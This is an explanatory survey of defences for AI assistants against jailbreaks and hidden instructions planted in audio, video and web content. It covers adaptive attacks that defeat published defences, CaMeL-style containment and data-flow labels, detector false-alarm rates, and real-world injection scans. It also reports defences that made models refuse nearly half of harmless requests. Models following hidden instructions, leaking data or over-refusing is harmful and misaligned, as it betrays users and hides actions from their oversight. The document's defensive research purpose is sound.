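The researchers tested the defence on Qwen2-Audio with altered recordings of harmful requests. Without the defence, the model gave a safe response 20.5% of the time. Patching 5% of the neurons in the language model raised this to about 99%. The model's answers to ordinary requests scored 6.80 for usefulness on a ten-point scale with patching and 6.77 without it.

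Djanibekov and colleagues used the true clean recordings when they measured safety, but used noise-reduction software to estimate clean versions when they measured usefulness. A real service would have to rely on estimates, because it wouldn't have a clean version of a recording that an attacker had altered. The figures therefore don't show that one working system achieves both results.

Noise reduction without patching produced safe responses 99.2% of the time and a usefulness score of 6.28. Patching therefore probably helps by preserving more of the model's usefulness, not by stopping more attacks. It also roughly triples the computation needed for each answer.

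The attacks were jailbreaks, and the researchers counted a response as safe if it didn't contain phrases typical of compliance. They point out that this test can count meaningless output as safe. Hidden instructions would also need a different test, because they may not ask for anything forbidden.

*Your voice can jailbreak a speech model* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the university behind the research, suggests that the SPIRIT defence can survive "a fully informed attacker". That goes further than the experiment, in which the attacker knew everything about the original model but prepared the recordings without accounting for SPIRIT.

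### What a fair test needs

A fair test of a defence should include an adaptive attacker (one who knows about the defence), attacks that differ from those used to build it, ordinary inputs that might trigger it by mistake, and a measure of how much it reduces the model's usefulness. Few of the studies above meet more than two of these requirements. The attention classifier was tested against an adaptive attacker, but ARGUS, ERASE and SPIRIT were not.

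Research on text shows how much that omission can matter. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adapted attacks that succeeded |
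|---|---|---|
| Marking which text to trust, or repeating the user's request | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

Meta-SecAlign is the training method that stopped every spoken command on the smaller model in Hong and colleagues' test. Those commands were fixed in advance, so the result gives little reason to expect it to stop an attacker who adapts. The same applies to the zero attack success rates for SecOPD and ERASE. Nobody knows whether those two defences would fail as badly, since Nasr and colleagues tested others and worked only with text.

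Nasr and colleagues explain that training on a fixed set of attacks teaches a model to resist those attacks, while real attackers keep looking for others. In their view, adversarial training gives meaningful protection only if the developer keeps searching for new attacks as the model changes, and then only against the kinds of attack included in the search. They also found that, on a selection of defences, an automated search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while the participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of them. Failing to find a successful attack doesn't prove that a defence is secure.

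Testing a defence on new commands is easier than testing it against adaptive attackers, and the drop in ARGUS's performance with 75 commands shows why such tests are worth including. Tests for hidden instructions must also vary the method of hiding. A defence that has been tried only on inserted voices should also be tested on echo-like perturbations, and one trained on perturbations should be tested on quiet speech.

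How practical a defence looks can depend on which ordinary inputs are used to test it. Liu and colleagues built a defence against commands played while a user is talking. It separates the voices in a recording and checks whether they are consistent with a single speaker. It reduced the success rate of foreign-language commands from 72% to 29% and of ultrasonic commands from 82% to 34%, outperforming two prompt-based defences. The researchers then tested it on harmless requests with different background sounds, using 200 requests for each setting.

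| Background | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|
| Station | 0% |
| Street traffic | 0.5% |
| Bus | 1% |
| Park | 1.5% |
| Cafeteria | 14% |
| Office meeting | 35% |

The defence raised almost no false alarms in streets and stations, but in meetings it treated colleagues' voices as possible attacks in a third of cases. Tests limited to streets and stations would have missed this problem, which matters because meetings are one of the main places where people want an assistant to listen.

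Besides raising false alarms, a defence can make a model less useful by causing it to refuse more often or understand less. One version of SPIRIT, which added a constant to a few neurons in the audio encoder, had a high defence rate but left the model transcribing 86% of words wrongly. A model that can't make out speech can't follow spoken instructions from either an attacker or its user.

Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, measured refusals directly by giving ten open models 100 harmful and 100 harmless spoken requests. They tried the harmful requests undisguised and with five jailbreaking methods. The success rates below are averages over all six versions.

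| Defence | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 17.1% |
| Separate model that screens the audio | 16.5% | 30.7% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.4% | 46.1% |

The warning stopped far more harmful requests than the other defence. But it also made the models refuse nearly half of the harmless requests, and few people would keep using an assistant that did that.

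## Limiting what a misled assistant can do

A defence that stops 99% of attacks still fails against someone who can keep trying. If each doctored file has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls 99% a failing grade in application security for this reason. Detection inside the model is also vulnerable to repeated attempts.

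Developers who use containment assume that some hidden instructions will work. They decide in advance what a model may do after processing media from an unknown source, and ordinary software enforces those limits. The rules depend on where a file came from, so nobody has to find the perturbation or faint text in it.

Suppose a user asks an assistant that can read and send email to summarise a stranger's video. A hidden instruction in the video leads the assistant to forward the user's recent emails to the attacker.

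### Giving the assistant fewer powers

The simplest safeguard is least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access and tools its task requires. Summarizing a video requires only the video and a way to display text, so the software can turn off access to the user's inbox and the tool for sending email before the model receives the video. The model may still write a valid command to send an email, but nothing will carry it out.

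If the model chooses its tools after processing a video, an attacker who has hidden instructions in the video can influence the choice. Chu (2026) observes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also gives attackers more to exploit.

Switching off email prevents the theft but not a false summary. It also blocks reasonable requests such as "summarise this video and email the summary to Priya".

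### Separating the model that watches from the one that plans

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the assistant into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted material. The quarantined model processes that material and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by a name, such as "summary 1", and ordinary software fills in the text later.

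Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) developed this idea into a system called CaMeL. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program, using only the user's request, and a special interpreter then runs it. For the request about Priya, the plan might be:

1. Load the video from the link the user gave.
2. Ask the quarantined model for a summary.
3. Email the result to Priya.

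The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model, in step 2. It can't add a step that forwards the inbox, because the program is already written and the model that wrote it never receives the video. As *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains, an injection into such a system can't add tool calls and can only make an answer wrong. But the program then uses the wrong answer, so Priya may receive a false summary or a harmful link in an email from someone she trusts.

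The protection also depends on the request coming only from the user. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that fixing the plan in advance doesn't prevent injections in the user's own prompt. If an ultrasonic command reaches the microphone while the user is talking, a voice assistant may treat it as part of the request and plan accordingly. Separation therefore works better against doctored files than against sounds played into a live conversation.

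### Tracking untrusted data

Suppose the user wants the summary sent to an address that the speaker gives at the end of the video. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and a hidden instruction can make it return the attacker's address instead. The plan is unchanged, but the email goes to the attacker. The CaMeL paper pointed out this flaw in Willison's original design.

Their remedy is information-flow control, which attaches a label to every piece of data and passes it on to anything derived from that data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a paper mainly from Microsoft, give the basic rule for a value z that comes from x and y:

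label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The symbol ⊔ means that z is at least as restricted as both of its sources. If x is trusted and y is untrusted, z is untrusted. A summary of a stranger's video is therefore untrusted, and so is an address taken from it.

CaMeL's labels record where a value came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the system. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call. The interpreter sets the labels, so a misled model can't mark the attacker's address as trusted. The table shows how this would work if the policy allowed email to trusted recipients and required the user's approval for others.

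| The user asks for | What the video can influence | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A summary | The summary | The plan contains no email |
| A summary, emailed to Priya | The text of the email | The email goes out, because the user named Priya |
| A summary, emailed to the address in the video | The text and the recipient | The user has to approve the recipient |

Labels that record who may read each value protect private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a case where an injection makes the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply, which the plan then sends. With labels, the reply would carry the same restrictions as the notes, and the policy could block it.

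Tracking has to cover every route that data can take. CaMeL updates labels only for the steps a program runs, but Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show in *The LLMbda Calculus* that a program can also reveal a secret through a step it skips. Their alternative has machine-checked proofs that its tracking is sound, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on a set of banking tasks.

Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database. One agent retrieved the data, and another summarised it and put the summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to an outside address. A video summary could carry an instruction between agents in the same way.

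Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, and none of the attacks in their benchmark then succeeded. For pictures, *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) proposes creating the label when software decodes the image and binding it cryptographically, so that it survives handoffs. Developers could in principle do the same for sound and video frames.

### The cost in completed tasks

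CaMeL completes fewer tasks because its planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before that output exists. Some requests don't fit the design at all, such as "watch this tutorial and set up my computer the way it shows", because the steps are in the video, which the planner doesn't see.

Researchers have measured this drawback several times, including in *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks automatically, and *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence. All the tests in the table used text.

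| Test | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoDojo*, using GPT-5.4-mini | 52.6%, down from 77.2% | 1.8%, down from 8.7% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, average of five models | 21.6 points fewer than without it | 0.2%, down from 12.9% |
| *SecureClaw* | 29.9% | 0% |
| *The Devil is in the Context* | 27.5% | 2.5%, down from 17.5% |

The loss was only 13.4 points for the two strongest models in the Peters-Gill study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so better planners may reduce it. But the researchers ran CaMeL without any policies on data. Garby and colleagues report that policy checks halve the number of banking tasks CaMeL completes, so the full system's loss is probably larger. CaMeL also uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on a typical task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections*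 (2025).

The test closest to video involves agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out every situation it expected, such as a cookie banner covering the page, before the agent saw the screen. These plans had about 40 branches each, compared with about four for text-based tasks.

The paper's main result is that this design kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On a single attempt, the agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 31 of 109 tasks (28%).

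The attacker can also exploit the plan's branches. If the perception model reports something false about the screen, the program may take a path that the planner wrote for a different situation. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this with misleading page content and perturbed pictures, both of which got past the cross-checks the team had added. A plan for a video could have the same weakness. For example, if the plan creates a calendar entry when the speaker announces a meeting, a hidden instruction could trigger the entry without any announcement.

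### Requiring evidence for each action

Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, try to keep a model's false conclusions from leading to actions. In their design, which they call evidence-carrying multimodal agents, the model can propose an action, but its own description of the material doesn't count as evidence. Separate, more limited programs examine the material and issue certificates recording what they found, where they found it and whether the source is trusted. A fixed rule then determines whether to allow the action, block it or ask the user.

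To send an email, the assistant needs evidence that the recipient is trusted, that the content matches what the user intended, and that any attachment is allowed. In the video example, nothing would connect the attacker's address to the user's request, so the system should block the email whether the model followed a hidden instruction or misheard.

The researchers give an upper limit on the probability that an unsupported claim gets an action approved:

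probability ≤ δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ ε_p

Here δ_schema is the chance that the list of required evidence omits something important, and δ_impl is the chance that a software fault bypasses the check. For each unsupported claim p, ε_p is the chance that a checking program wrongly certifies it. If δ_schema were 1%, δ_impl were 0.5%, and two unsupported claims each had a 2% chance of certification, the limit would be 5.5%. The formula doesn't guarantee that these numbers are small, so developers have to measure them.

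Zhang and colleagues tested the design in several ways:

- They attacked the checking programs directly. At first 15% of 1,500 attacks got an unsafe action approved. After four fixes, none of 1,700 did.
- They ran the complete system on 200 constructed tasks. It blocked all 140 unsafe actions and completed all 60 harmless tasks. With a sample this small, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.7%.
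- In 120 browser tasks, it allowed no unsafe actions and completed 85.7% of the harmless ones.

For comparison, GPT-5.4 allowed 99% of unsafe actions when asked to judge whether proposed actions were safe. The best of four improved versions still allowed 79%.

The system's protection depends on several independent checks. When it consulted only one kind of checking program, 40% of the attacks that relied on false beliefs succeeded. In a separate stress test, 428 of 600 attacks on a page's structure and metadata fooled the software that reads the page. The paper also reports a perfect score on 7,488 recorded tasks, but in that test every certificate was assumed to be correct.

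The tests covered screenshots, documents and web pages, not sound or video. The rule about email recipients should carry over easily to sound and video, since the evidence comes from the user's request. An action that depends on the video's content, such as paying an invoice shown on screen, is harder to check because the checking program would also have to read the video, and the same perturbation might mislead it.

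### Asking the user to confirm

When a policy doesn't establish whether an action is safe, the usual fallback is to ask the user. Voxtral-Mini's requests for confirmation could have stopped some of the emails in AudioHijack, but they depended on the misled model to generate them. Software can require approval regardless of what the model does.

Approval helps only if users understand what they are approving. A user who asked for a summary would probably reject an email to an unknown address with her messages attached if the approval prompt showed it, but she couldn't spot it if the prompt mentioned only continuing the task. The attack is harder to spot when the user did ask for an email, because the attacker needs to change only one detail, such as the recipient. Google improved Gemini's content classifiers in November 2025 after researchers found that attackers could get the voice assistant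 to carry out actions that users had never knowingly approved. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* and Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026) reported this when the details became public in June 2026.

People who see too many prompts also start approving them without reading. Software that tracks data can show fewer prompts, because it needs to ask only about actions that break a policy. Kolluri and colleagues counted how many approvals an agent using OpenAI's o3-mini needed on the tasks it completed, and how many tasks it could complete without any.

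| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Tracks untrusted data | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Also separates the models (FIDES) | 18.8 | 50.1% |

These results complicate the usual comparison between protected and undefended agents. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies made protected agents work without approvals but let undefended ones do anything. If the undefended agent also has to ask before consequential actions, an agent with tracking can do more on its own. But Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve harmless actions and stop malicious ones, and didn't test this with people.

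The same researchers let users endorse a whole source, so a user can approve an email containing a ten-item to-do list once instead of approving ten actions. This is risky for media with hidden instructions, because a user could watch an entire video, find nothing wrong and endorse it, and the hidden instruction would then reach the planner as trusted data. A safer design would have the quarantined model extract the steps as text and let the user endorse only the text she has read.

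### False summaries and slanted advice

The main objection to containment is that it controls the assistant's actions, while an attacker may only need to change its answer. In the original example, least privilege or a fixed plan would prevent the email, but the user could still receive a false summary, biased advice or a link to a fraudulent site, and be harmed by acting on it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output among three gaps in CaMeL's security.

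*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested text attacks that supplied false data instead of commands. They succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent, 25.0% with CaMeL's separated models and 23.1% when its policies were also on. A classifier designed to detect injections caught none of the 108 false-data attacks. CaMeL's near-zero attack success rates in other tests therefore apply to injected commands but not to injected false data.

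A false answer is arguably less dangerous than an unauthorised action because it does harm only if someone believes it, so it makes sense to deal with actions first. But people often ask for a summary because they don't intend to watch the video, so they may have no way of noticing an error. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, slanted advice alone made simulated users far more likely to approve a product.

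A hidden instruction can make an assistant misreport a video that seems accurate to everyone who plays it. Defenders of containment can also point out that a stranger's video may contain lies without any hidden instruction, but other viewers can hear those lies and dispute them.

Separation limits how far the deception can spread. If the quarantined model receives only the video and a request for a summary, it can't use the user's private messages to make a false answer more convincing. The summary also keeps its untrusted label, so if the user later asks the assistant to act on it, the policies still apply. In the 2023 attack on PandaGPT, by contrast, an instruction in the model's first reply affected the rest of the conversation.

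*Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes checking output before the user receives it. This is easier for links than for misleading emphasis or omitted warnings, because software can compare a link with a list of known sites. A second summary from an unrelated model might expose some errors, but perturbed pictures got past Foerster and colleagues' cross-checks, so agreement between models doesn't prove that a summary is accurate.

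Developers' published safeguards combine several of these measures. Google's *mitigating prompt injection attacks*, written when Gemini 2.5 was current, lists classifiers that look for injections, reminders to the model to stay on the user's task, removal of suspicious links, user confirmation and security notices. The list applies to Gemini in general and has no separate item for audio or video. Kolluri and colleagues report that OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot also rely on human confirmation for consequential actions. Copilot's chat feature in one code editor runs read-only tools automatically and asks before running others. Under such a rule, an assistant could fetch and summarise a stranger's video without asking for confirmation.

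## Whether checking can keep pace with longer and richer input

Limits on an assistant's powers don't protect users from false summaries, so services still have a reason to check media for hidden instructions. Pessimists argue that these checks will fall further behind as inputs grow. Their argument has four premises:

- People can't review media as fast as others produce it.
- Automatic checkers receive a reduced version of the media.
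- Attacks are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate buries reviewers in harmless files.
- Attackers adapt once they know what a checker looks for.

The premise about false alarms is the strongest. The one about reduced versions applies less to hidden instructions than to other harmful content.

### Human review

A single request to Gemini can include 9.5 hours of audio, more than a reviewer could listen to at normal speed in an eight-hour workday. No large service could have people play everything its users submit.

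Having reviewers play every file wouldn't solve the problem, because a hidden instruction is by definition one that an ordinary listener or viewer doesn't notice. Reviewers are more useful for examining files that software has flagged, with aids such as slowed playback or a preview of what the model receives. Their workload then depends on the number of flagged files rather than the total hours of media.

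Unlike human review, automated checking can scale with the amount of media. An assistant already runs a large model over every recording it processes. A check that adds 5% to that computation still adds 5% when the amount of media doubles.

Cost is a bigger obstacle for a platform that wants to check every upload, including those no assistant will process. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web pages for injections and ruled out machine-learning detectors as too expensive at that scale, even though it had only text to process.

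### What an automatic checker receives

If the checker is a video-language model, it receives a long video as sampled and compressed frames. In September 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported a test of whether cleaning the sampled frames helps such models find harmful content. They combined five models, 11 defences, five types of attack and three kinds of content (sexual content, crime and violence), and tested each of the 825 combinations on 100 videos. The defences included compression, noise removal and rebuilding the picture.

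The test used only videos that had already got past the model without a defence, so the detection rate started at zero. With a defence, it was still zero or in single digits for most combinations.

| Model | Average share of videos detected after cleaning |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-32B | 8.2% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 7.9% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 2.4% |
| ShareGPT4Video-8B | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO | 0.1% |

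Because the researchers selected videos that had already fooled the models, these figures don't show how often the models miss harmful content in general.

Some failures happened because the system never sampled the frames with the harmful content, and cleaning can't restore frames the model doesn't receive. But detection was even lower when the content was in every sampled frame, at 3.0% compared with 4.9%, although people could see it clearly. The researchers suspected that token compression was removing the detail. Removing a compression step in tests with two of the defences raised detection from 4.8% to 11.0%. Compression is therefore one cause, but most of the videos still went undetected without it.

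A defence designed for video detected 3.4% of the videos, no better than the 4.2% average for the ten defences designed for still images. The video defence relies on smooth motion from one frame to the next, but the 32 sampled frames could be seconds apart.

The choice of model affected detection rates more than the choice of defence did. The model alone explained 25.4% of the variation in those rates, and the defence alone explained 3.1%. The researchers attribute the 54.2% left unexplained to interactions between factors, so a particular defence may still suit a particular model.

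The study also did not measure false alarms, because it counted only harmful videos. A model that reported harmful content in every video would have scored close to 100%. Some of the small improvements after cleaning could therefore come from models reporting harmful content more readily, whether or not it was there, rather than getting better at detecting it.

Zhu and colleagues studied content that models failed to report, not injected instructions. A content moderator fails when a harmful frame never reaches the model, but an instruction in a frame that an assistant never receives is harmless because the assistant can't follow it. A checker that examines exactly the same frames and tokens as the assistant can therefore ignore the rest of the video.

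The pessimists have a stronger case when the checker and the assistant receive different versions of the same input. A platform might check a video once, using 32 frames, before thousands of people give it to assistants that sample other frames. Gemini's agentic mode makes checking harder still, because a service would have to check each passage as the assistant loads it.

### False alarms

The self-review detector tested against AudioHijack caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of clean recordings. Suppose a service runs it on a million recordings, of which 100 are hostile. It would catch 28 attacks, miss 72, and wrongly flag about 40,000 clean recordings. Only about one in 1,400 flagged recordings would be hostile. At five minutes each, reviewing the flagged recordings would take more than 3,300 hours.

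The general formula is:

share of flagged files that are hostile = r·t / (r·t + (1 − r)·f)

Here r is the share of files that are hostile, t is the share of hostile files that the detector catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. The table uses the numbers from the example and changes only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Clean recordings flagged | Share of flagged recordings that are hostile |
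|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40,000 | 0.07% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3% |
| 0.025% | 250 | 10% |
| 0.0028% | 28 | 50% |

A reasonable target is one real attack in every ten flagged recordings, though the workable ratio depends on how many reviewers a service has. To reach that target, the detector would need to flag only about 0.025% of clean recordings, or one in 4,000, which is 160 times lower than its measured false-alarm rate. Even then, the detector would still miss 72 of the 100 attacks.

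A much better detector has the same problem. The attention classifier in the AudioHijack study caught 93% of altered recordings, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were altered. But the 98% figure depends on how common attacks were in the test. If half the test recordings were altered, the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.9% of the clean ones. At those rates, it would catch 93 attacks among the million recordings and raise about 19,000 false alarms.

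Longer recordings make the target harder to meet. A detector that checks an hour of audio in 15-second pieces makes 240 decisions. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of clean pieces, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean hour is:

1 − 0.999²⁴⁰ ≈ 21%

A detector that checks an hour-long recording piece by piece could wrongly flag only about one piece in a million if the false-alarm rate for the whole hour is to stay at 0.025%. Giving the recording a single overall score avoids this requirement, but a short altered passage may then have little effect on the score.

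The figure of 100 hostile recordings in a million is an illustration, and the true number could be lower. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed text injections on about eight web pages in a million. If hostile recordings were that rare, the self-review detector would catch about two of the eight in each million and still flag 40,000 clean recordings. The workable false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.002%, or one in 50,000.

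Google got many false alarms even in text when it scanned web pages for prompt injections, because the scan also matched research papers, educational posts and security articles that discussed them. A filter that searches transcripts the same way could flag a podcast about prompt injection.

The argument assumes that a person has to review every flagged file, but a service could instead respond to a flag by turning off the assistant's tools for that request. About 40,000 users would then lose some convenience, but nobody would have to listen to their recordings. Acting without review is acceptable when the response is mild and easy to reverse, but a flag alone would be a poor basis for deleting files or banning the people who uploaded them.

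Another option is to run a second detector on everything the first one flags. If the second had the same rates as the self-review detector and its errors were independent, false alarms would fall from 40,000 to 1,600, but attacks caught would also fall, from 28 to about eight. A second check is worth adding only if it detects most of the attacks that reach it.

### How quickly attackers adapt

Laboratory tests support the premise that attackers adapt. The attention classifier did worse against attackers who knew about it, as did most of the text defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Google treats the problem as permanent, and Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it isn't the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on."

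Adapting an attack to avoid detection can make it less effective. The reduction was small in the test by Chen and colleagues, though, and an attacker might well accept a slightly less reliable recording that was much harder to detect.

Injections on the public web show much less sign of adaptation. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates, each a wording with minor variations, accounted for 95% of the cases. They also looked for copies of the affected pages from a year earlier, and 66% of the pages with such a copy already had an injection then.

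Some of this repetition may come from the method. The researchers searched for known phrases and variations on them, so they would have missed injections with new wording. The people who wrote the injections may also have had little reason to change the wording if few services were blocking it. Their habits so far are therefore weak evidence of what they would do if checking became common.

### Length, cheap checks and checks on actions

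Longer input can also hinder the attacker. Longer recordings weakened AudioHijack, but altering a longer passage restored most of its success. An assistant that searches a long recording and loads short passages could also strengthen the attack again, because an altered passage would make up more of what the assistant processes at one time.

An attack may also fail on a long input because the assistant fails too. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 language models to summarize web pages containing injections, in four formats.

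| Format of the page | Injections followed | Attempts that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Everything the server sent | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The longest format looks safest partly because many of its pages were too long for the model to process. The snapshot results are more encouraging, because that format produced few errors and the models still followed fewer injections than with plain text. The researchers think the page's structure gave the models clues that some of the text was hidden.

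Richer input may therefore help a model recognise an injection, even though it also gives attackers more places to hide one. The same could be true of video, which this experiment didn't include. If software merges a caption track into a plain transcript, the model can no longer tell that the captions were switched off or that nobody spoke the words. Keeping that information might help the model treat the text as suspect.

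Better evidence supports running checks that need little computation on every file, at least when the instruction consists of words. Khodayari and colleagues searched all 1.2 billion pages for 3,963 phrases, checking for every phrase in a single pass. Collecting and processing about 200 terabytes of pages took roughly four weeks with 50 programs running in parallel. The search found 27,860 matches, and two reviewers confirmed 12,075 of them as injections. The reviewers were able to handle that many partly by grouping similar matches and judging each group together.

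About 10,700 pages were false alarms, a rate of less than 0.001%, which is well below the 0.025% that would be workable in the recording example. The rate was this low because the phrases are rare in ordinary writing. It is unknown how many injections the search missed, and the researchers say it could miss ones that are disguised, unfamiliar or not in English.

A service could apply the same method to captions, transcripts and text that software reads from sampled frames. Recognizing speech and on-screen text takes more computing than reading captions, and the recognition software makes mistakes. Checks that need little computing can keep pace with readable and spoken instructions in familiar wording, but they would not find perturbations, which are the hardest attacks for people to notice.

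Checks on a model's actions scale best. If 1% of a million summaries lead to an email, there are 10,000 emails to check, whether each recording lasts a minute or ten hours. Software can approve most of these emails by confirming that the user named the recipient, without deciding whether any recording is hostile.

This advantage shrinks as people let agents do more. An agent that takes 50 consequential actions for each request requires 50 times as many checks as one that takes one. And like other forms of containment, checks on actions don't stop false summaries.

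### Injections found on the web

How urgent this is depends partly on what attackers already do. For text, the best evidence comes from a study by Khodayari and colleagues, who took most of their data from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In that sample they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, which belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts, or website addresses. Adding data from two search services for internet-connected systems brought the totals to 15,387 injections and 2,042 hosts.

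The injections had a variety of aims, and some had more than one.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or make its output useless | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Override the system's instructions for an unclear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate, or obtain good reviews | 1,521 |
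| Obtain confidential data | 13 |

In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own sites, often to interfere with software that copies pages, so many of these aren't attacks in the usual sense. Injections that tried to steal data, the danger that most worries security researchers, made up less than 0.1% of the total.

The techniques were simple. Nearly all the injections (99%) were instructions to abandon the model's task and do something else, and 43% also used language typical of jailbreaks. About 87% were invisible to people. Most of these were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata, and others were hidden with methods such as tiny text or text the same colour as the background.

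The injections also seldom worked in the summary test, where small open models followed 4.2% of them and closed commercial models followed 0.6%. The closed models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of cases. In six cases, a model identified the injection but followed it anyway. The test covered only summaries, so it doesn't show how often an agent with tools would take a harmful action.

The study searched only text, so it couldn't find injections in audio, video or other media. It lists this as a limitation that may lead it to underestimate the risk to agents that work from screenshots. Common Crawl also has limited coverage of social media feeds, where people share many of the clips and voice recordings that an attacker might alter.

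Google's scan, which also used Common Crawl, had similar results. According to SecurityWeek, the scan found pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search engine manipulation and helpful guidance, along with some malicious attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's conclusion that it saw few advanced attacks and that attackers had not yet used published research at scale. However, Khodayari and colleagues report that Google measured a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

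### Reports of real attacks

Criminals have since tried indirect prompt injection in several settings. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Zscaler, a security company, had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described emails that Barracuda, another security company, had found. The emails were designed to deceive both recipients and their AI assistants.

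The website and email cases both used text. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal attacking an AI assistant through an instruction hidden in sound, pictures or video. The known cases, including those on finished products, are demonstrations by researchers.

The OECD's incident database has an entry on AudioHijack, but the entry is not evidence that anyone has used the attack on a real victim. Its summary describes a demonstration by researchers from China and Singapore. The database nonetheless classifies AudioHijack as an "AI Incident", and the entry's AI-generated explanation describes harm as "realized or highly plausible".

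The lack of confirmed cases is only modestly reassuring. The large scans didn't examine media, and a user who received a slanted summary might never suspect that the recording had caused it. An unauthorised email would leave a record, but an investigator might blame a stolen password or an ordinary mistake by the assistant. Still, if such attacks were already common and causing obvious losses, security companies would probably have found at least one.

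### Whether attackers will turn to media

The argument against urgency is that text attacks are easier to produce. An attacker can write an injection in a minute and copy it to thousands of pages or emails. AudioHijack needed far more computing for each recording, as well as the parameters of the target model or a closely related one. Criminals rarely choose a harder method while an easier one works, and according to Google they don't yet make much use of even the published text attacks.

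The opposing view is that better defences for text will push attackers to hide instructions in recordings and pictures instead. Text injections are the easiest kind to filter, particularly when 54 templates cover 95% of known cases. Attackers in other fields have often moved to a less protected route after defenders closed the usual one. But there is no direct evidence yet that this is happening with AI assistants, and attackers may first try new wordings, which are still much easier to produce than perturbations.

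The effort an attack takes also matters less where media is the only thing the attacker controls. A meeting participant can add sound to the recording but can't edit the assistant's other sources. An applicant who has to submit a video to a lender is in a similar position. These attackers have a reason to use media even if text attacks remain easy elsewhere.

The first hidden instructions in public media may come from the people who make it rather than from criminals. On the web, thousands of injections were attempts to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material. Musicians, podcasters and film-makers have similar reasons to interfere with AI systems that process their work without permission, and they already control the files. An instruction meant for a company's data-collection software could also disrupt an ordinary listener's assistant.

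A scan of public media would show whether people have begun to put even simple, readable instructions into video and audio. Researchers could extract the captions, speech and on-screen text from a large sample of videos and podcasts and search them for known phrases, much as Khodayari and colleagues did with web pages. This method wouldn't find perturbations.
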